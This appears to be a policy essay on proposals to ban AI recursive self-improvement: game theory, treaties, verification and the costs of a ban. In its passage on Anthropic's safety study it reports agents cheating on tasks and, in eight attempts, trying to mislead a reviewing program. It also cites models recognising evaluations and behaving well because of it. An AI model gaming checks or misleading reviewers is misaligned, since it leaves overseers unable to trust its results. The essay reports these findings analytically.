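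Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the worse outcome, since not starting RSI is the natural default. To explain how it could happen, he describes two tenants in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn down both apartments. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but each may as well do so if the neighbour does. Conitzer suggests they might both light candles out of habit, after years of lighting tiny ones that did no harm, when the shops suddenly sell only big ones. AI companies have similarly got used to their rivals pushing ahead with less ambitious methods.

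Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two extremes. If a second recursive self-improvement (RSI) process added half as much damage as the first, the same arithmetic would give a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. If r were above 2, neither player would start a process.

The problem a ban has to solve depends on which game the players are in. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will obey, so a ban needs penalties. At r = 3/4 the gain from starting is 1/4, and an expected penalty larger than that would make both players hold back and leave both better off. A law can impose such a penalty on two companies in the same country.

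In a Stag Hunt, the players only need enough confidence in each other. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. If the damage doesn't add up, starting gives 1 − r regardless, while holding back gives −r(1 − q) on average. Holding back is therefore better when

$$q > \frac{1}{r}$$

At r = 3/2, a player should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, but at r = 10 it needs to be only 10% sure. Two governments that both considered RSI extremely dangerous could therefore keep to an agreement even with poor verification.

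### What the game leaves out

Developers have automated their research in small steps, none of which looked decisive. Conitzer calls the idea of a button that starts recursive self-improvement (RSI) a convenient abstraction, and points out that someone can start a so-called RSI process that goes nowhere. He adds that people could make the decision to start RSI a sharp one by defining a clear red line.

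Both players also have the same r, whereas real ones disagree about the danger. Suppose the damage is no greater if both start than if only one does, and one player thinks r is 1/4 while the other thinks it is 3/2. The optimist will start regardless of what the pessimist does. The pessimist, knowing this, does best by starting too. One optimistic government could therefore be enough to cause a race that the other considers a disaster.

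Conitzer sets the value of a rival's RSI at zero and says it could be positive or negative without affecting his argument. The value doesn't affect which choice is better for either player, but it does affect how often a race leaves both worse off. Suppose the damage adds up and a rival's RSI also lowers a player's payoff by 1 through lost power or security. If both start, each ends up with −2r, which is worse than 0 however small the danger, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every r between 0 and 1. People who talk about a race with China seem to have something like this in mind.

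The game's players choose once, at the same time, but real states can watch each other and respond. A state that expected its rival to notice and catch up within weeks would gain little by cheating. Cheating would be much more tempting if the rival would need a year to notice.

The biggest gap may be that nobody knows r. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. He thinks people disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI that stayed mostly inside computers, while others pictured AI that ran factories and built new ones, or AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. A single number can't represent that disagreement,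 and Conitzer concludes that nobody can assert that RSI is safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

### A ban in one country

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A ban on AI research automation would slow American companies less than a full stop would, because they could continue with human researchers.

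METR's figures for Anthropic allow a rough estimate of how long the American lead would last. If the company is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up, a ban would cut its pace to about 1.2 times the earlier rate. If all American developers fell back to 1.2 while a Chinese rival automated its research and reached 1.9, the rival would gain 0.7 months of progress every month and close a six-month lead in about nine months. If the rival reached only 1.4, the lead would last two and a half years.

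These numbers are only illustrative. The six-month estimate is a year old, METR was guessing about the 80%, and a Chinese company might not benefit as much from automation as Anthropic does. But they suggest that a unilateral ban would give a government limited time to negotiate and would be hard to sustain for ControlAI's 20 years.

Chinese developers are interested in automating their research. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called RSI "a very plain idea".

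Export controls could lengthen the American lead, because a fast research loop needs many chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Washington limits which Nvidia chips Chinese buyers can get and has recently tightened access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

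The controls also make a joint ban harder to negotiate. The Straits Times reported in November that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The US-China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Chan and colleagues suggest that countries could also state whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. Deterrence would let a state penalise a rival without a law that binds both. It would also carry some of the danger of pre-emptive attack that Chan and colleagues warn about, especially if one side mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret research programme.

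### MIRI's draft treaty

A treaty would address the objection about rival states more directly. Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have written one of the most detailed drafts. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence until it could be done safely, which might take decades. The two countries would make up the Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. Either country could also veto decisions by the technical body that ran the treaty day to day.

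The first part of the treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would have a lower ceiling, 10^23 operations, so that developers couldn't get around the ban by continuing to improve them.

These limits are much stricter than those in ControlAI's plan, which requires a licence only above 10^25 operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so its developer could not have built it under the treaty. The experiments in the earlier example of AI agents improving a training recipe used 10^23 operations each, and every one would need approval under the treaty. People could still use existing models.

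The second part restricts research. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but think limits on compute would fail without it. As algorithms improved, even ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress.

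The treaty would stop research that contributes to frontier AI or would make the treaty harder to verify. Its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes network designs, training algorithms and ways of generating data. The restrictions apply to research by people as well as by AI, so a professor working out a better training algorithm on a whiteboard could break the rules. Scher and colleagues want to exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The definition also leaves out methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts, so developers could probably still make existing AI agents somewhat more useful.

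Under the third part, coalition countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full speed they perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second, so a run of 10^24 operations would take two years and a run of 10^22 about a week. A hidden cluster within the size limit would therefore be nearly useless for training a frontier model but good enough for small experiments.

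Only members of the treaty could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The coalition would use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from other states. It would then turn to diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues want global enforcement because they expect that, without it, an agreement between only the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

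Much of this is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these failures and conclude that their proposed treaty has to be stricter, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. But stricter enforcement also carries a greater risk of starting a conflict, particularly with a state that already has nuclear weapons.

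The treaty goes well beyond a ban on AI improving AI, because it would also forbid large training runs and human research on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing benefits from AI, imposing costs on industry and ceding America's technological lead. Someone who worries mainly about losing to China might still prefer the treaty to a unilateral ban, because China would have to stop too.

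The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues may be weak on AI research automation in particular. They wrote that if an AI system could already automate much of AI development, governments would need to control how people used finished models as well as limit training. The proposal omits controls on use because they would be more invasive, and because Scher and colleagues hoped the treaty would take effect before anyone built such a system. That hope was reasonable in November 2025. Since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's merged code, a treaty signed today would probably need at least some of those controls.

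### Which checks would find automated research

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare verification tools before they need them. They cite two reports from July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker and colleagues. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. A ban on AI improving AI would also apply to small experiments, which a scheme for large-scale work would not cover.

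Several of the methods in MIRI's draft are mainly for locating and counting a country's chips. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would do this using supply-chain records, power consumption, satellite images and visits. This would limit the size of a secret AI workforce, but it wouldn't show what a known data centre was being used for.

Monitoring how people use the chips would come closer to detecting AI research done by AI systems. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would first have to distinguish training from inference. The treaty permits inference with existing models, so inspectors who saw only that a data centre was running such a model would classify its agents' research as allowed. They could detect experiments the agents launched if those were large enough to need approval.

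Countries would also check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence on each other's projects. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. An interviewer could ask a researcher whether AI agents had designed an experiment, so interviews are more relevant to a ban on research automation than chip counts are. But interviews and insider reports become less useful as AI agents replace researchers.

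Inspectors could also check training methods. Under MIRI's treaty, any training run that needs approval may use only techniques on an official list. If inspectors found a new technique, they would have evidence of forbidden research, whether people or AI systems had done it, and they wouldn't need to observe the research itself.

A narrower ban, covering only the use of AI to improve AI, would demand less from each country than MIRI's treaty but would be harder for countries to verify. If human research remained lawful, a company could say that its engineers had invented a new technique, and inspectors would have to prove otherwise. A foreign government could ask for the AI agents' logs, or ask the engineers to explain the technique in a comprehension audit, but either would reveal the company's most valuable secrets to a rival. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among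 the risks of their own, less intrusive checks.

A waiting period might be easier to check. Two governments could agree to leave each newly trained frontier model unused for 60 days, and inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was running it. The inspectors would still need to know about every large training run, but chip monitoring is fairly good at finding these.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

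Scher and colleagues don't expect countries to adopt their treaty soon. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments. The United States and China have taken a small step of this kind, but they have not moved towards an agreed ban.

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week, and he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. The US government calls it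 the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump's officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the sense used by ControlAI or MIRI.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. It compares them to the voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took during the Cold War to avoid misunderstandings. In Conitzer's terms, the arrangements might help a little in a Stag Hunt, where the problem is a lack of confidence, but hardly at all in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

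Bessent gave the clearest account of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other to serious incidents. He didn't mention using AI systems to improve other AI systems, and testing before release wouldn't cover most of that work.

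Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar found no public explanation of how either government would monitor it.

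It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the November round. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December, and neither has published anything about the dialogue that lists AI self-improvement as a topic. The closest official language is Xi's call to ensure that "AI remains under human control", which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua. A negotiator could interpret that as covering AI research, but it would be a very vague basis for a ban.

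Beijing has shown some signs of taking the underlying danger seriously. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than Beijing's.

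Trump seems further from accepting limits. He said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also said people had to watch it carefully. Bills such as the one from Sanders and Casar would direct the American government to seek international agreements, but a president who rejected the idea could negotiate slowly or not at all. He and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

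## What a ban would give up

A ban would have drawbacks even if every company and country obeyed it. AI agents can also do safety research, and losing that work would be the most awkward drawback for supporters, who want AI to be safer.

### Safety research by AI agents

The best evidence of what a ban would give up comes from an August 2026 study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrained smaller models to reduce ten known failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, inventing facts, cheating on tasks, and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

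Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. An agent would propose a method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, send it to a separate program for scoring, and post the result where the other agents could read it. A run lasted up to 48 hours. Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

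$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls sharply if a method does badly on one benchmark. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

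The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the chips that trained the models.

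The comparison is biased towards the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap that agents closed with the 20% that people closed, but the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

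A second experiment came closer to what a ban would target. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against that audit, so the score may overstate how safe the model became.

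Chen and colleagues also say that they studied only failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, and they say their methods might have harmed abilities they didn't check. They add that researchers at frontier developers might have done better than their 28 participants. The paper's first title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a stronger claim than the current one.

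The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the model that confirmed the cheating, so the checker would probably share any blind spots the agents had.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the hardest safety questions are unlike the ones in this study. It separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where human judgement may be systematically wrong. Whether a much more capable model would misbehave after release is a fuzzy question, because nobody can safely release it to find out.

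Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that people will treat ten experiments that share one false assumption as ten reasons for confidence, when together they provide about as much evidence as one. A company could therefore convince itself that a dangerous model was safe, even if no AI system had tried to deceive it.

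Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will help capability research more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to score. A model can get a good safety score without being safe if it behaves well because it recognises the test. Lermen cites tests of Mythos Preview in which about 1% of transcripts showed the model saying that it was being evaluated, while probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29%.

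A ban would give safety researchers more time to prepare for each new capability but take away AI's help. If METR's figures are right, it would cut Anthropic's pace from 1.9 to about 1.2 times its earlier rate, so each new capability would take about 1.6 times as long to arrive. By this rough calculation, safety researchers would end up less prepared only if AI would have made their work more than 1.6 times as fast. A speedup that large seems likely for work on failures with good benchmarks. It may not be for fuzzy questions, where faster work that produces false confidence could be worse than slower work.

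### Could a ban exempt safety work?

An exemption would in theory avoid this trade-off, though some versions of the ban don't need one. A ban on fully autonomous RSI would have allowed Anthropic's study, because people chose the failures, benchmarks and rules. ControlAI's found-system rule would probably have forbidden it, because one trained model did most of the work of retraining another.

The simplest exemption would allow any AI research whose purpose is safety. Anthropic released the software behind the study so that other people could align their own models. An engineer could replace the deception benchmarks with programming tests, and the agents would then do capability research by the same method. Some safety work also improves capability directly, since a model that no longer invents facts or cheats on tasks is a better research assistant. starship006 (2024) thought the rule in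 *A Narrow Path* would give up too much and doubted that anyone could separate major from minor AI contributions. Safety research is no easier to separate from capability research.

A limit on the size of experiments wouldn't solve the problem either, because any limit that allowed the Anthropic study would also allow useful capability research. Each of the study's 1,601 attempts took half an hour on one chip, or about 2×10^18 operations at roughly 10^15 operations per second. Together they would use about 3×10^21 operations, far below the thresholds in the bills. Each attempt was about 60 times larger than the test in which the transformer proved 26 times as efficient as the older LSTM design.

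A regulator could instead approve a list of safety benchmarks, allow agents to improve models only on those benchmarks, and have outsiders score the results. It could also extend the capability check to reject methods that made a model clearly better at other things, as well as those that made it worse. In Anthropic's study the check covered three abilities, so a method that made a model better at running long experiments could have passed. The list of benchmarks would also leave out rare or newly discovered failures, for which no benchmark exists yet.

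A stricter exemption would let AI agents test other models, monitor them and look for hidden goals, but nothing the agents wrote could go into those models' training. This would be fairly easy to enforce, since investigators could check whether an agent's data or code had entered a training run. Engineers would still learn from the test results what to fix, so a little of the speed-up the ban is meant to prevent would return. The ban would also block the kind of work Chen and colleagues did.

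The best compromise may be to let agents retrain small models on approved benchmarks, with outside scoring, and require people to apply the results to frontier models. The methods in Anthropic's study carried over to larger models, so this compromise could preserve much of their value. Methods for improving capabilities would carry over too, so the approved list and outside scoring would matter. But some failures appear only in the most capable models, and agents would still not be allowed to correct those.

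### Delayed benefits

A ban would also delay some of the benefits that better AI could bring to medicine and science. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill by saying that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake".

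His objection is strongest against a broad ban. The table gives rough estimates of the delay that restrictions of different breadth would cause. The third row holds only if METR's figures apply to the whole industry, in which case something two years away at 1.9 times the old pace would take 38 months at 1.2 times.

| Restriction | What could continue | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fully autonomous RSI | Everything companies are known to do now | None at present |
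| 60-day waiting period | Research with the previous model | About four months for superintelligence, in Gould and Bostock's simulation |
| Ban on AI contributions to AI research | Human research and large training runs | About 14 months for an advance now two years away |
| Pause on advanced AI development | Use of existing models | At least as long as the pause, for anything that needs a new frontier model |
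| MIRI's draft treaty | Use of existing models, small training runs and narrow applications | Possibly decades |

A ban would give up much more if automation were about to cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures, and perhaps technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, years or decades earlier. They add that progress outside AI might not speed up as much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. For example, designing a drug faster does not shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for two years.

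A carelessly worded ban could stop doctors and scientists from building new AI systems, though none of the proposed bans would stop them from using existing ones. Suppose a hospital's researchers have Claude write the training code for a model that detects tumours. The ban proposed in ControlAI's 2025 brief would apparently forbid this, because it would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, including small ones. A ban limited to general-purpose frontier models would allow it and give up little of the protection that supporters want, because a tumour detector can't help design its successor.

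Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that people can enjoy AI's growth and abundance only if they avoid its risks. How well this answers Castro depends on the size of the risk. If the benefits would last 100 years and a ban delayed them by 14 months, the delay would reduce the total benefits by about 1.2%. The ban would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about 1.2 percentage points. This calculation treats each year's benefits as equally valuable. Even if the ban were worthwhile by this measure, some people could die during those 14 months of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

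### What developers would lose

A ban on AI coding tools in AI research would affect AI companies immediately. Google has said that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas. Willison describes 2026 as the year programming with agents took off at OpenAI too.

In METR's controlled pilot study of one task, work that took 4.4 hours with Fable 5 would have taken eight with the earlier Opus 4.6. Without any AI, it would presumably have taken even longer.

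A ban would slow the whole company less than it would slow individual tasks. The fall from 1.9 to 1.2 in METR's figures means progress would be about 37% slower. Engineers who feel twelve times as productive with AI would see the ban as a drastic loss, and their employers would lobby against it accordingly, even though AI progress would slow by only about a third. Some supporters want the ban because it would slow progress.

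Other losses would benefit no one. Companies use much of the same code to train models and to serve customers, so an engineer would have to fix a bug by hand in the training version that Claude could lawfully fix in the customer version. Companies might also find it hard to return to the working methods of 2024. Experiments by Shen and Tamkin suggest that staff who learned to program with AI may never have developed the skills they would need.

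### Power over who may automate

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favourite. Under a system like Khanna's, an agency could do this without refusing anyone a licence, by approving one company's research in a week and leaving its rival's application waiting for a year. If the favoured company kept improving at 1.9 times the old rate while the rival fell to 1.2, it would gain a lead that year equal to more than eight months of progress at the old rate.

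The government might also exempt its own military or intelligence agencies from a ban, and they could become the only organisations automating AI research. Chan and colleagues worry that automating the main functions of a state could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. A ban with such an exemption would increase that danger.

The fear of unchecked power is an argument for a ban as well as against government discretion. Without a ban, an intelligence explosion inside one company could give its managers secret access to systems far better than anyone else's, and Chan and colleagues mention that people with such access might use it to manipulate important officials.

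Drafters could reduce the risk of favouritism by writing fixed rules instead of letting officials decide case by case, setting the same deadlines for every company, and applying the ban to the government's own laboratories. A fixed waiting period would leave the least room for abuse. But the agency could not then lengthen the wait for an unusually dangerous model, a power Amodei considers important.

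### Stored computing power

A ban might also make an intelligence explosion faster if the ban ended or collapsed. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, raised this objection to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to pause software progress just before an explosion while they continue to build up computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then building with dry wood inside. The extra chips could help people make AI safer, but they would also speed up the explosion if the agreement failed.

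A ban on AI research automation could have the same effect, because companies would keep buying chips to serve customers and train models. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Two years at that rate would multiply it by about 11. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would be six times slower with a tenth as much compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

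If the same relationship holds in reverse, an explosion that began after a two-year ban would be about six times as fast as one that began now. The 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would shrink to about three. Three months is probably an underestimate, since it leaves time for only one large training run, but society would still have much less time to react. It would also have had two more years to prepare.

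Limiting chips as well as research would address the objection most directly. The day after publishing its plan, the AI Futures Project suggested a version that does this, and noted that limits on compute are easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. For a ban on AI research automation, this would mean adding a cap like Aguirre's. The cap would also restrict ordinary products, so the ban would lose some of its appeal as a narrow measure.

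*Plan A*'s answer is that if the deal broke down, chips built after it was signed would be destroyed, for example through kill switches that the rival country controlled. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It might work between two governments that had agreed to it, though a government might refuse to let a rival switch off its data centres. It would be an extraordinary measure for Congress to impose on American companies as part of a domestic ban.

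Engineers could also modify chips to run finished models but not train new ones. This would partly solve the problem, because the chips could still run millions of AI researchers but not the training experiments those researchers would need.

Ending a ban could cause a sudden jump in automated research. Khanna's bill would end its general ban when federal rules took effect, and if the agency approved many projects at once, companies could start using all their new chips for automated research at the same time. An agency could avoid this by raising the compute limit for such research in steps. A waiting period would cause a much smaller jump, because developers keep automating their research with older models while they wait.

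### Improving research jointly

In December 2025, two researchers at Meta proposed an alternative that would give up very little. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) call for "co-improvement", in which developers build AI systems that are good at doing research with people instead of systems that replace them. Developers would create benchmarks for research collaboration and train models to do well on them, much as they have done for programming.

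People and AI would work together at every stage of research, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and writing up results. The aim would be better research rather than more papers. Weston and Foerster think this would be faster than pursuing autonomous AI, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer the work. They also expect some safety problems to shrink as models improve. Jailbreaks, for example, work partly because models fail to recognise the trick.

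Anthropic's study offers some evidence against the claim about speed. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no clear difference. But each run in the first group received only one human idea, at the start, which is much less than the continuing collaboration Weston and Foerster have in mind. The tasks also had clear scores, and people might contribute more on questions where results are harder to score.

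The proposal would satisfy some supporters of a ban better than others. It fits Bengio's call to ban fully autonomous RSI, at least while people still do part of the research. It could also meet the Beijing requirement of human approval and assistance. Researchers who had worked closely with an AI system would also have a better chance of passing a comprehension audit.

ControlAI would probably reject Weston and Foerster's proposal because it would give trained models a major role in improving other trained models. MIRI's supporters would object to its purpose as well as its methods. Weston and Foerster want to find the next big advance sooner, and they generally favour publishing results openly, with some restrictions where needed to prevent harm. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity",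 whoever does it, because such algorithms could eventually make it possible to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They argue for collaboration partly because AI is not yet mature enough to do the research alone, and that reason will weaken as AI gets better. They hope people will always remain a necessary part of decisions, but their proposal has no rule to keep people involved once a company could go faster without them.
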